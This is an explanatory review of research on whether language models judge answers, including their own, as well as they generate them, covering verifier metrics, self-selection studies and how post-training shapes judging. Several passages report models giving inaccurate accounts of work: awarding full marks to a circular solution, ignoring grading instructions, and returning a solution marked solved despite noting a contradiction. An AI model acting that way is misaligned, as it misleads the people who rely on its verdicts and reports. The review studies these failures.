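# Generating and judging in language models: whether post-training teaches a model to evaluate its own output

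## Producing an answer and judging one

Language models can judge answers as well as produce them, and many systems have a model check its own answer to decide whether to keep it. But a model that solves a problem easily may still approve a bad solution to it, and researchers disagree about how much training contributes to this.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) describe one such case in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They asked OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra to mark a student's answer to a school problem: Jeff has twice as many toy cars as trucks and 60 vehicles in all, so how many trucks does he have? The student gave the correct figure, 20, but never derived it. The answer appealed to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and argued that the number had to be 20 because no other number would fit the collection. In marking it, the model wrote out the missing derivation itself, with t trucks and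 2t cars, so that 3t is 60 and t is 20. It then credited the student with that equation, treated the invented principles as unnecessary but harmless, and awarded 3 out of 3, a grade that the instructions reserved for solutions with no flaw in the reasoning.

The instructions asked for a strict grade of the student's reasoning, but the model gave full marks for a derivation it had supplied itself. A lenient marker could partly defend the grade, because the student's answer does mention, amid the jargon, that 20, once doubled to give the cars, completes the set of 60.

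### What judging covers

Generating means producing an answer to a prompt; some papers call it production or solving. Judging means choosing among, ranking, scoring or accepting existing answers. The literature's many names for it include discrimination, evaluation, validation and verification. In self-evaluation, a model judges its own answers.

Judging covers four tasks. The simplest to set up is choosing among candidates, as in a multiple-choice exam. Its difficulty depends on the wrong options. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), GPT-4 picked the right summary of a document every time when the alternatives were far off topic, but 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. Choosing also only compares the candidates with each other, so the best one may still be bad.

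Scoring assigns a number to a single answer, like the 3 out of 3 above. Accepting or rejecting gives only a yes or no, and a model that does this is called a verifier. A score is easy to convert to a yes or no. For example, Sun and colleagues counted a grade of 3 as acceptance and anything lower as rejection. Scores can also be used to choose among several answers by taking the one with the highest score.

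Locating an error requires more than judging whether a solution is sound, because the judge has to name what is wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of long solutions in which experts have marked the errors, tests the two separately. One measure records whether the model correctly calls a solution sound or flawed, and the other records whether the error it identifies is the one the expert found. Separate measures make sense because a judge can reject a flawed solution for a bad reason.

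Conversely, a judge can see the fault and accept the answer anyway. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a solution to a problem about a 52-hour television show, with the lines in scrambled order, so that totals appeared before the figures that made them up. The model recomputed every value, called the order "not ideal" and gave full marks, although its instructions included a worked example in which the same defect earned 1 out of 3.

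Neither case above is self-evaluation. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the circular truck solution on request, and the researchers shuffled the lines of the television solution. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) distinguishes methods in which a model grades another model's output from methods such as P(True), in which a model estimates the probability that its own answer is correct. It describes this kind of self-evaluation as unreliable in smaller models.

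A judge's accuracy can depend on who wrote the answer, even when the judge didn't write it. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro gave exactly the right mark to 67.6% of mathematical solutions written by language models, but to 37.7% of those written by students. A judge's accuracy on work by one kind of author is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on work by another.

*The Generative AI Paradox* includes a related test, in which a model answers questions about the content of its own output instead of judging its quality. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house and building it. When the researchers asked about the story, GPT-4 said the friends had sketched only one design. This test is closer to reading comprehension than to judging, but a model that misreads its own text is unlikely to judge it well.

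### How developers train a language model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to predict each token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text from the ones before. This uses trillions of tokens; the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models with a published training history, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but only continues text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy.

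Those later stages are called post-training. They usually begin with fine-tuning on demonstrations, in which developers show the model prompts paired with good responses. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now only in the responses, so it learns to answer a question instead of extending it.

Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one as better. In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model on these pairs to score responses, then adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and tunes the language model on the pairs, raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

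Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is for tasks with a checkable result. The model attempts each problem several times, a program compares the final number with the known answer or runs the code against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) points out that when every prompt allows such a check, developers need no reward model and avoid the noise it would add.

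Developers of current models often depart from this textbook order. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers typically alternate between post-training techniques and tests until the model meets its specification. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, merged them, and only then fine-tuned the result on demonstrations. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports that work on reasoning and agents often skips preference tuning. Many developers also add a stage of mid-training on carefully chosen mathematics, code and long documents before post-training.

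Because post-training recipes vary, a finding about how one recipe affects judgment may not apply to another. The companies behind the leading models do not publish their full recipes, and Lambert observes that those models receive extensive training as judges because laboratories and customers use them that way. When such a model judges well, an outsider can rarely tell which stage of training is responsible.

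### Where models judge their own work

The most direct use of self-evaluation is to draw several answers from a model and let it pick the best. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters to follow each piece of its own writing with a verdict on whether it was safe. The model's single default continuation was safe 94.6% of the time on average across five tests. When it wrote eight continuations and kept the one its own verdicts favoured, the figure rose to 98.2%. A judge about 86 times larger, also choosing from eight continuations, reached 99.4%. Because the model was specially trained to judge, these results are no evidence that an ordinary model would select as well.

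Revision loops use the model's judgment differently, to decide what to change in an answer, so the model must identify what is wrong and not just sense that something is. Lambert describes Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which the model criticises its own answer against a written principle, such as whether the answer encourages violence, and then rewrites it. The model repeats this with further principles, and the final version becomes an example for fine-tuning.

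A model can also supply its own training reward. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) does this for creative writing, where no program can check the result. The model judges its own stories, and training favours the ones it rated highly. Tan and colleagues instead reward the model for judging correctly. Their model gives a verdict on its own solution to a mathematics problem, and a rule checks whether the verdict is right. Training with this check corrects the model's errors in judgment, whereas training on its own story ratings passes those errors on to its writing.

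Agents are the least obvious case. An agent is a model that works in steps and calls tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. In the standard loop, software runs each tool call and returns the result, and the loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. So in every such run the model judges that the work is finished, even if nobody asked it to. *What Broke & Why* counts knowing when to stop among the things that only reinforcement learning teaches.

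*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) compared models with human contestants on olympiad problems in early 2025. People usually knew whether they had found a solution, whereas the models almost always claimed to have one. Newer models sometimes detect a problem but don't act on it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) includes a question about a beam in which a stated gauge reading contradicts the physics. GPT-6-Astra reported that it could not solve the problem. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the model of the beam, but still returned a solution marked as solved.

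A model that can tell when it is likely to be wrong may also decline to answer. Tan and colleagues used their model's verdicts this way on benchmarks unlike its training data. The model still answered 90% of the questions, and its accuracy on those rose by about 5 percentage points.

Many of these uses rest on the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) calls this the working premise of picking the best of several samples, but it also cites a software-testing study in which models were better at writing expected test results than at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. Selection requires only that a model approve its right answers more often than its wrong ones, so it can work even when the model writes better than it judges.

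### Three views, and where they part

One view is that training teaches a model to produce good answers but doesn't teach it enough about judging them. *The Generative AI Paradox* proposed this in 2023, and Sun and colleagues argue the same of today's reasoning models. A second view is that judging is the easier task, much as picking a name from a list is easier than remembering it, a comparison that *The Future of Facts* (2026) develops. A third view is that the ability to judge is already present before post-training, which only has to draw it out. Lambert's "elicitation theory" says this of model abilities in general, with the reservation that it fits light post-training better than the heavy kind used for frontier models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a variant in which mid-training instils habits of checking and backtracking, and reinforcement learning amplifies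 them.

More than one of these views could be true. Judging could be easier in principle, yet models could still do it badly because training neglected it, and a good prompt could bring out a neglected ability. But the views lead to different expectations on four points.

Preference tuning trains a model on ranked pairs of answers, and researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model to rank answers or only to write the kind that ranks higher. It is also unclear whether practice at solving problems teaches a model to check solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) examines this second question by training models either to solve problems or to check solutions, and comparing the results.

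The truck problem raises the question of whether a model marking a solution judges the reasoning or only the final answer. It is also unclear whether models are weak at judging solutions in general or specifically at judging their own, where the misunderstanding that caused an error may also keep the model from noticing it.

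## How the gap is measured, and why measures disagree about its direction

To tell whether a model judges better or worse than it generates, a researcher needs a score for each ability and a way to compare them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, for instance, take the difference between the two scores. But both scores depend on the test's setup, and changing it can reverse the sign of the difference for the same model.

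### Picking the true answer among distractors

In the most familiar design, the model sees a question with one right answer and several wrong ones, called distractors. Its judging score is the share of questions on which it picks the right answer, and its generating score is the share it answers correctly without seeing any options. These scores are not directly comparable, because guessing averages 25% on four-option questions and almost zero on open questions. Easy distractors also inflate the judging score, as the off-topic summaries did for GPT-4.

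The options alone can even reveal the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with ten options per question, the model was right 41% of the time, against 10% for guessing. On the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options, it reached 83%. Without this training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that also sees the question may not use the shortcut, so these results don't show that models normally exploit such clues.

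Chandak and colleagues also compared three tasks on the same questions. In multiple choice, the model saw all the options at once. In verification, it saw one option at a time and judged it true or false. It earned credit for a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one. In generation, it saw no options. They ran Qwen3 models of several sizes on MMLU-Pro, and the older Qwen2.5 models on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

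Multiple choice was much easier for the models than generation or verification on both tests. Judged by multiple choice, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters seemed to have nearly mastered the material, yet the largest models, with 32 billion, generated the right answer only about 60% of the time. Verification scores were close to generation scores, and the smaller models were worse at verifying answers than at generating them.

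Part of the contrast between multiple choice and verification comes from the scoring rule, which counts a verification as correct only if the judge is right about every option. A judge that is right about each option 95% of the time, with independent errors, is right about all ten only about 60% of the time. So a verification score of 60% on MMLU-Pro is compatible with 95% accuracy on single answers, which are what a verifier has to judge in practice.

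A model can also have similar average scores on generation and verification while succeeding on different questions. On the MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50% on verification and 52% on generation, but question-by-question agreement between the two was only 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two outcomes therefore differed on nearly three in ten questions.

### Accepting or rejecting a single answer

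A verifier can reject right answers or accept wrong ones, and a single accuracy figure mixes the two errors. Two rates keep them apart. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the solver, the model that wrote the answers, is right with probability p, the other measures follow:

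accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

verifier gain = precision − p

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduced verifier gain, which is the improvement in accuracy from keeping only the accepted answers.

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and compare three invented verifiers.

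| Verifier | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Lenient | 90% | 60% | 70% | 69% | 9 points |
| Strict | 50% | 10% | 66% | 88% | 28 points |

Out of 100 answers, 60 of them right, the lenient verifier accepts 54 right ones and 24 wrong ones. The strict verifier accepts 30 right ones and 4 wrong ones. The strict verifier makes more mistakes overall (34 compared with 30) because it rejects half the right answers, but it is more useful as a filter, since it accepts 7.5 right answers for every wrong one, compared with 2.25 for the lenient verifier. If the system can draw another sample, it can try again after rejecting a right answer, but accepting a wrong answer ends the search.

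*The Future of Facts* adjusts accuracy by subtracting the score a judge would get by always giving the more common verdict. In the example that score is 60%, which leaves 0 points for the verifier that always says yes, 10 for the lenient one and 6 for the strict one. The lenient verifier still ranks first. That ranking makes sense for someone who wants a model's verdict on a single claim, since they have no second sample to draw and both kinds of error hurt.

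The paper's example is of this kind. Asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted a true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time, for an average of 84%. Guessing would average 50% on that test, so the model closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. It still judged better than it generated, but by less than the difference between 84% and 50% suggests. If Alice proposes the true score and Bob a false one, the model accepts only Alice's score 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither.

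For a system that does draw more samples, the better verifier depends on how many it can afford. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a system that draws N samples, submits a random one of those that the verifier accepts, and fails if it accepts none. The chance of submitting a right answer is

precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. With one sample, the lenient verifier in the example yields 54% and the strict one 30%, both worse than the 60% that the solver manages with no verifier at all. With three samples the lenient verifier still leads, by 68% to 63%. From four samples on the strict verifier is ahead, and it levels off at its precision of 88%. Verifier gain describes only that limit.

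This calculation assumes that every problem is equally hard, but real problems vary in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, solves the average MATH problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be correct on 96% of them. Iyengar reports an actual figure of 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample.

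In the extreme case, the hypothetical solver would always solve 60% of the problems and never solve the rest. Of the answers the strict verifier accepts on a first pass, 88% would still be correct, but more sampling would solve no new problems, so the gain would come entirely from withholding doubtful answers.

Verifier gain also depends on the solver. It is positive whenever the TPR exceeds the FPR, but it is small when the solver is already right nearly all the time. With its TPR and FPR unchanged, the strict verifier would gain 38 points for a solver that is right 30% of the time and 8 points for one that is right 90% of the time. A smaller gain in a newer model therefore doesn't prove that it judges worse than its predecessor.

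### Agreement between generator and validator scores

Another design uses the probabilities inside the model and asks whether it is readier to endorse the answers it is likelier to write. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, give a model the words "A poodle is a kind of" and record the probability q that it continues with "mammal" (strictly, with the first token of the answer). They then ask the same model, now in the role of validator, whether it is true that a poodle is a mammal. Each role gets a score in log-odds:

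generator score = log(q / (1 − q))

validator score = log(probability of "yes" / probability of "no")

The researchers collect these pairs of scores for many questions and candidate answers, including answers the model would rarely write, and compute the Pearson correlation. The correlation is 1 if the two scores rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, answered that poodles are mammals but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability as a continuation. "Fruit" was its most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", but it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit. The correlation between its continuation probabilities and its answers was 0.76 across the whole set of such categories and 0.58 for synonyms in context.

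On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the correlation was only 0.19, but it was calculated from right answers alone. Excluding wrong answers is enough to lower the correlation, because much of it comes from the model scoring right answers above wrong ones both when generating and when judging. For the categories, the correlation drops from 0.76 to 0.55 when only the true pairs are counted.

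An older consistency measure checks only whether a model endorses the answers it has just generated, so a model that said yes to everything would score perfectly. The correlation avoids this flaw but doesn't measure accuracy either. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues trained models to rank answers as validators in the same order as they did as generators, which raised the correlation by 0.32 on average. On TriviaQA, Gemma's correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the model became worse at both judging and generating. It accepted 40% of right answers, down from 64%, and the right answers fell far down its ranking of likely continuations.

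A correlation also doesn't give the direction of the gap, because a low value shows only that generating and judging are weakly related, not which of them is more reliable.

### Picking the best of one's own samples

When a model chooses among its own samples, the wrong options are its own mistakes. The central metric in *Mind the Gap* (2024) is the generation-verification gap, which is how much a model improves by filtering or reweighting its samples with its own judgments. Accuracy starts at the single-attempt level, which on average equals the accuracy of picking a sample at random. It can rise at most to coverage, the share of problems on which at least one sample is right. The difference between the two is the headroom.

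Even very high coverage can be of little use. In one case Iyengar describes, Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually produced a correct answer to 98% of MATH problems, but its most frequent answer was correct for only about 43% of them.

Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, tested self-selection on 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each problem. At least one was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a right one on only 41.9%, which Jain describes as recovering 36% of the headroom. If headroom runs from single-attempt accuracy b up to coverage, then

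(41.9 − b) / (54.7 − b) = 0.36

and b is about 34.7%. In problems rather than percentages, a single attempt would solve about 30 of the 86, self-selection solved 36, and a perfect selector would have solved 47.

GPT-5.4-mini's results can be cited as evidence for a gap in either direction. On 11 problems, the model had a right answer but chose a wrong one. Jain takes this as evidence that models judge worse than they generate, and writes in the paper's subtitle that generation "outpaces" self-selection. But selection also gained about six problems over a single attempt. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines a positive generation-verification gap as selected accuracy above single-attempt accuracy, so by that definition the result favours judging.

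Comparing selected accuracy with coverage is biased against judging, because a selector can't pick a right answer that isn't there, so selected accuracy can never exceed coverage. Comparing it with the accuracy of a single attempt is biased in favor of judging, because any selector that does better than chance will score higher. On the 47 problems where at least one solution was right, GPT-5.4-mini selected a right one 77% of the time, whereas a random pick would have been right about 63% of the time. Its judgment therefore contained some information about which of its solutions were right, but not much.

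Jain also reports that the shortfall was larger for the stronger generator, but the comparison covers only two model families. The other model, Gemini-3.5-flash, recovered 43% of its headroom. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points (three of the 86 problems) when a stronger model from a different family did the selecting, and fell by 2.3 points (two problems) when a weaker one did.

Recovery can be much higher elsewhere. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues on which hidden tests decide whether a fix works. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the issues, and eight attempts included a working fix for 79.0%. A selector that filtered the candidates and then compared them in pairs reached 76.4%, recovering 78% of the headroom. The tasks and the selection procedure both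 differ from Jain's, so the contrast doesn't show that models judge code better than mathematics.

### The same candidates in a different format

The judging procedure affects the measured gap even when the model and the candidates stay the same. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight patches for each of 300 software issues and then choose one, seeing only the issue and the patches. Always taking the first patch resolved 26.3% of the issues. Scoring each patch separately and taking the highest score resolved 28.3%, a gain of 6 issues, while comparing patches in pairs resolved 33.3%, a gain of 21. Separate scores tend to cluster near the maximum. In one case the judge gave 10 out of 10 to 15 of 16 solutions, which made the choice almost random.

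*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found the same problem when GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but picking its top-scored response recovered only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Much of the correlation came from prompts where the four responses were all good or all bad, which doesn't help in choosing among them. Within a single prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and two thirds of the pairs of responses had identical scores.

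Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of responses directly. Recovery rose from 21% to 61%, so the judge could detect differences that its scores did not reflect. Some deliberately easy pairs inflate both figures, and the advantage of direct comparison was less consistent with four candidates.

More candidates make the choice harder. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for research agents, found that judges were less accurate when they had to pick out one sound piece of work among four to seven flawed alternatives than when there was only one alternative. Some drop is inevitable, since the judge has to prefer the sound candidate to every alternative and a random guess succeeds less often.

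Giving the judge more information helps. Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept the pool of patches fixed and showed the selector more of the surrounding code, which raised recovery from 24% to 40%. Adding more judges may not help, because they tend to accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote lowers precision whenever it multiplies the false positive rate by a larger factor than the true positive rate. Real judges met that condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a graduate-level science question set.

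A claim about the gap has to specify the candidates, the format and the baseline, all of which are missing from "GPT-5.4-mini judges worse than it generates." A usable claim is that when GPT-5.4-mini chose one of eight of its own AIME solutions, it scored about 7 points higher than a single attempt and 13 points lower than a perfect selector.

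## The view that training teaches producing and leaves judging behind

One possible explanation for the gap between generating and judging is that models judge poorly because training seldom rewards them for judging well. The argument for this starts with what each stage of training scores, and whether any stage rewards a model for a correct verdict, such as "this answer is wrong", or penalises it for an incorrect one.

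### What each stage rewards

Pretraining scores a model on every token in a text. The loss for a token is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave it before seeing it. If a text contains the words "this answer is wrong", the model's score for predicting them depends on what the writer wrote, not on whether the answer was wrong. When a reviewer makes a mistake, the model gets the lowest loss by predicting the mistake. *The Generative AI Paradox* argues that this objective encourages reproducing text directly, and understanding it only as far as that helps with reproduction. The paper adds that a model learns from many authors at once, so it may favour text that looks typical over text that is right in its details.

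When developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations, they choose good responses, so the model learns to imitate them without having to identify what would make a response bad. It practises judging only when the response is a judgment, such as a teacher's comments on an essay.

RLHF trains judging more directly, but usually in a separate reward model, which learns to score the better of two responses clearly higher. The language model never has to compare two responses or give a verdict, and developers normally release it without the reward model. DPO instead adjusts the language model's own probabilities for the two responses, but this does not establish whether the model can then rank them when asked.

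Under RLVR, a model often comments on its own work as it reasons, but these comments affect the reward only through the final answer. Suppose a model working on the truck problem gets 20, the correct answer, writes "that can't be right", recomputes and gets 20 again. The comment was false, but the attempt succeeded, so training makes the whole attempt more likely, including the comment. If the model instead gets 30, correctly writes that this is wrong, and then settles on 40, training discourages the true comment along with the rest of the failed attempt. Over many attempts, true comments should lead to right answers more often than false ones do, so the model learns something about checking work it can still change. But RLVR doesn't reward it for accurately judging a finished solution.

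This argument applies to the standard training recipe but not to every current model. Tan and colleagues rewarded their model for correct verdicts, and Lambert observes that the leading models are trained extensively as judges.

### Judgments in the training data

One reply is that ordinary text is full of judgments. Pretraining data include book reviews, corrected homework and forum threads in which one person points out another's mistake. To predict what follows "the error is in", a model has to find the error. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, note that most instruction datasets, which hold the prompts and responses used for fine-tuning, also contain plenty of classification tasks. When the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, for example, the verdict is the response, so training scores it directly.

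But these judgments differ from the ones a model makes when it checks itself. People made most of the mistakes in pretraining text, and labelling a sentence takes less work than following a derivation. So the reply shows that training includes judging, but not that it includes enough of the kind a model needs to check its own output.

*The Future of Facts* gives the reply some experimental support. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on plain statements of invented facts, for example that a made-up remedy cures a made-up disease. The training contained no questions and no false statements labelled as false, but the models learned to tell the true statement from a corrupted one before they could produce the answer. They had presumably learned to answer yes-or-no questions in earlier training, so the experiment shows that an existing ability to judge can extend to new facts, not that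 plain statements create that ability.

In the same experiment, however, the models failed to learn a judgment that training had not taught. When the researchers changed the answer in every training sentence and trained the models further, the models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. The researchers find this unsurprising, because nothing in the data marked the old answer as wrong.

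Reinforcement learning can also improve one kind of judging while harming another. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tested how well models judge their own attempts after RLVR. Judging from the final answer alone improved along with solving, but judging from the full reasoning could get worse. That fits the argument from rewards, since RLVR rewards final answers. A model trained to use tools over many steps judged reasoning much better than models trained in other single domains. The researchers point out that such a model must keep evaluating what its tools return, so it practises judging even though its verdicts aren't rewarded.

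### Models compared with people

*The Generative AI Paradox* tested its hypothesis in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The hypothesis compares models with people. If a person and a model generate equally well on a task t, the person should understand the task better by more than some margin ε:

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here g is a score for generating and u is a score for understanding. In the main experiments, u was the share of questions on which a model or a crowd worker chose the right answer from several options. The 13 language datasets covered dialogue, reading comprehension, summarisation, common sense and inference. For the human g, crowd workers rated the human-written answers in each dataset.

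A dataset supported the hypothesis if a model did at least as well as people at generating but worse than people at picking. At least one of the two models met this condition on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both met it on 7.

A model can meet this condition and still judge better than it generates, as in the paper's own image experiments. On DrawBench, a set of image descriptions, the image generator Midjourney produced a matching picture for 63% of the prompts. The best version of OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, picked the right one of two pictures 85% of the time, while people were right every time. The researchers count this as support, because OpenCLIP did worse than people and they assume that Midjourney draws better than people do. Yet the machines scored higher at judging than at generating on all four image sets. The comparison is rough, since it involves two different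 systems and guessing would score 50% at judging. But it shows that a model can judge worse than people do without judging worse than it generates.

The steepest drop in the paper, GPT-4's fall from 100% to 19% on the news summaries of XSUM, is likewise between easy and hard distractors, not between generating and judging. To make the hard distractors, the researchers swapped up to two names or other entities in the source text for others of the same type, then had GPT-4 summarize the altered text. People had written the correct summaries, so GPT-4 had to choose a human summary over a polished one of its own. A preference for its own style could have lowered its score even if it was able to spot the errors.

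Like GPT-4, crowd workers often preferred GPT-4's answer to the human one, and they cited its length, style and detail. But when asked to find the correct answer, they remained highly accurate even with the hard distractors. GPT-4 therefore did fail at the task, but perhaps because it didn't put correctness ahead of style.

The paper's other main test, in which models answered questions about their own output, has a weaker human baseline. The researchers assumed that people could answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly, but did not test this.

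An appendix reports the opposite pattern on writing tasks with strict rules, such as writing a ten-word sentence whose third word is "soft", seventh is "beach" and tenth is "math". GPT-4 often broke these rules, and models were often better at judging whether an output obeyed them than at obeying them. More recently, Sieker and Zarrieß found in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* that many models are substantially better at judging whether language suits its context than at producing language that does. A model's training is the same whichever task it later faces, so a general lack of reward for judging cannot by itself explain why models are better at judging on some tasks and better at producing on others.

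The paper offers its account of training objectives as a hypothesis for later work and does not compare models trained differently. Its experiments do suggest that generating and judging are less closely linked in models than in people. Across tasks, judging scores rose more steeply with generating scores for people than for GPT-4, although GPT-4's judging scores for XSUM and one other dataset came from the hard distractors. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) cites later studies with conflicting results, one that found a strong correlation between generating and judging and another that found the two need not go together.

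### Choosing among a model's own samples

Jiang and colleagues removed both the human baseline and the outside distractors. In their test, a model writes four answers to a question. Its generating score comes from one of the four chosen at random, and its judging score comes from the one it picks after seeing all four. Because both scores draw on the same answers, a model that picks at random will, on average, get the same score for judging as for generating.

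They tested 14 models, up to GPT-4 Turbo, on four sets of questions: school mathematics (GSM8K), trivia (TriviaQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and open-ended instructions (MT-Bench). Their null hypothesis, the claim a statistical test tries to reject, was that the models were no better at judging than at generating. They report that 54 of 56 tests failed to reject it.

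That count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers made their own thesis the null hypothesis and counted every inconclusive result in its favour. Failing to reject a null hypothesis means only that the data are compatible with it, and they may be just as compatible with a modest advantage for judging. For example, Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, scored 2.2 points higher on GSM8K when it picked the answer than when the answer was picked at random. That is a difference of 29 of the 1,319 questions, but it was not statistically significant.

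The 55 individual differences listed in the paper are more mixed, with 28 positive, 25 negative and 2 zero. For the four models that the researchers name among the strongest, 14 of 15 are positive, though none exceeds 2.1 points on the tests scored out of 100. These results are not independent, because the models answered the same questions, but they look more like a small advantage for judging than no advantage. Jiang and colleagues also report that the difference tends to grow with a model's ability.

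Some of the reported p-values also look too high. Llama 2 13B gained 1.4 points on TriviaQA, or about 250 of the 17,944 questions the paper lists. The researchers used McNemar's test, which compares the number of questions that only the model's pick got right with the number that only the random sample got right. Even if the number of questions that only one of them got right were as large as the two scores allow, a lead of 250 would give a p-value of about 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper reports 0.07, so at least one more test should probably have favoured judging.

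Differences may also be small because the models had little to choose between. The researchers kept the randomness of sampling fairly low, so the four answers would often have agreed, leaving nothing to gain by picking among them. A randomly chosen answer from GPT-4 Turbo was already right on 93.6% of the GSM8K problems, so better choices could add at most 6.4 points.

Formatting errors exaggerate the worst result. Llama 2 7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on TriviaQA, but in 26% of cases its reply did not name one of the options. In those cases, the researchers gave it the score of its worst answer. When they asked it to write out the chosen answer instead of giving a number, it scored 29.3%, still below a random pick.

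The study's most useful evidence about post-training comes from five models tested both as base models and after post-training. Their percentages of correct answers on GSM8K were as follows.

| Model | Base: random sample | Base: own pick | Post-trained: random sample | Post-trained: own pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2 | 8.6 | 20.4 | 17.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 16.8 | 16.8 | 28.3 | 22.8 |
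| Llama 2 70B | 44.0 | 46.2 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.6 | 35.0 | 76.9 | 77.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.7 | 78.8 | 92.2 | 92.8 |

The Llama 2 models behave as the view predicts. After post-training, the 70B model generated about as well as before, but the answers it picked were right 9.6 points less often. Picking got worse relative to generating in all three sizes. In Llama 3 8B, the generating score doubled, and picking improved even more, from 3.6 points below generating to 1.0 above. The comparison is complicated by unusable replies, since about 13% of the replies from the Llama 2 70B base model and the 13B chat model named none of the options. Even so, the same developer's post-training seems to have left judging behind in one generation of models but not in the next.

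### The pretraining objective or the training data

Jiang and colleagues expected post-training to improve judging because instruction data includes classification tasks. When they found no improvement, they turned to pretraining. Predicting the next token resembles generating more than judging, so they repeated their tests on two models with different pretraining objectives. Flan-T5-XXL was pretrained to restore passages removed from a text, and Flan-UL2 was pretrained on a mixture of similar tasks.

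Both models gained from picking among their own answers. Flan-T5-XXL gained 5.8 points on TriviaQA and 6.0 on TruthfulQA, while Flan-UL2 gained 4.2 and 4.8. Jiang and colleagues could reject their null hypothesis on both tests. The differences on GSM8K and MT-Bench were small. The researchers conclude that next-token pretraining may be part of the reason other models pick poorly, but warn that the models also differ in their pretraining data.

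Alternatively, both models may have picked well because they had practised choosing among given options, regardless of their pretraining objective. Their names refer to Flan, a collection of instruction data that Jiang and colleagues list among the datasets with many classification tasks.

Testing T5 without the Flan data and a next-token model with it could separate these explanations. If the objective matters, T5 should still pick well and the next-token model should still pick poorly. If the data matter, the opposite should happen. Jiang and colleagues ran neither test. They found that other instruction-tuned models, whose data probably also contained classification tasks, showed no consistent benefit. But this counts against the data explanation only if those models were trained on a comparable number of such tasks, which the study does not establish.

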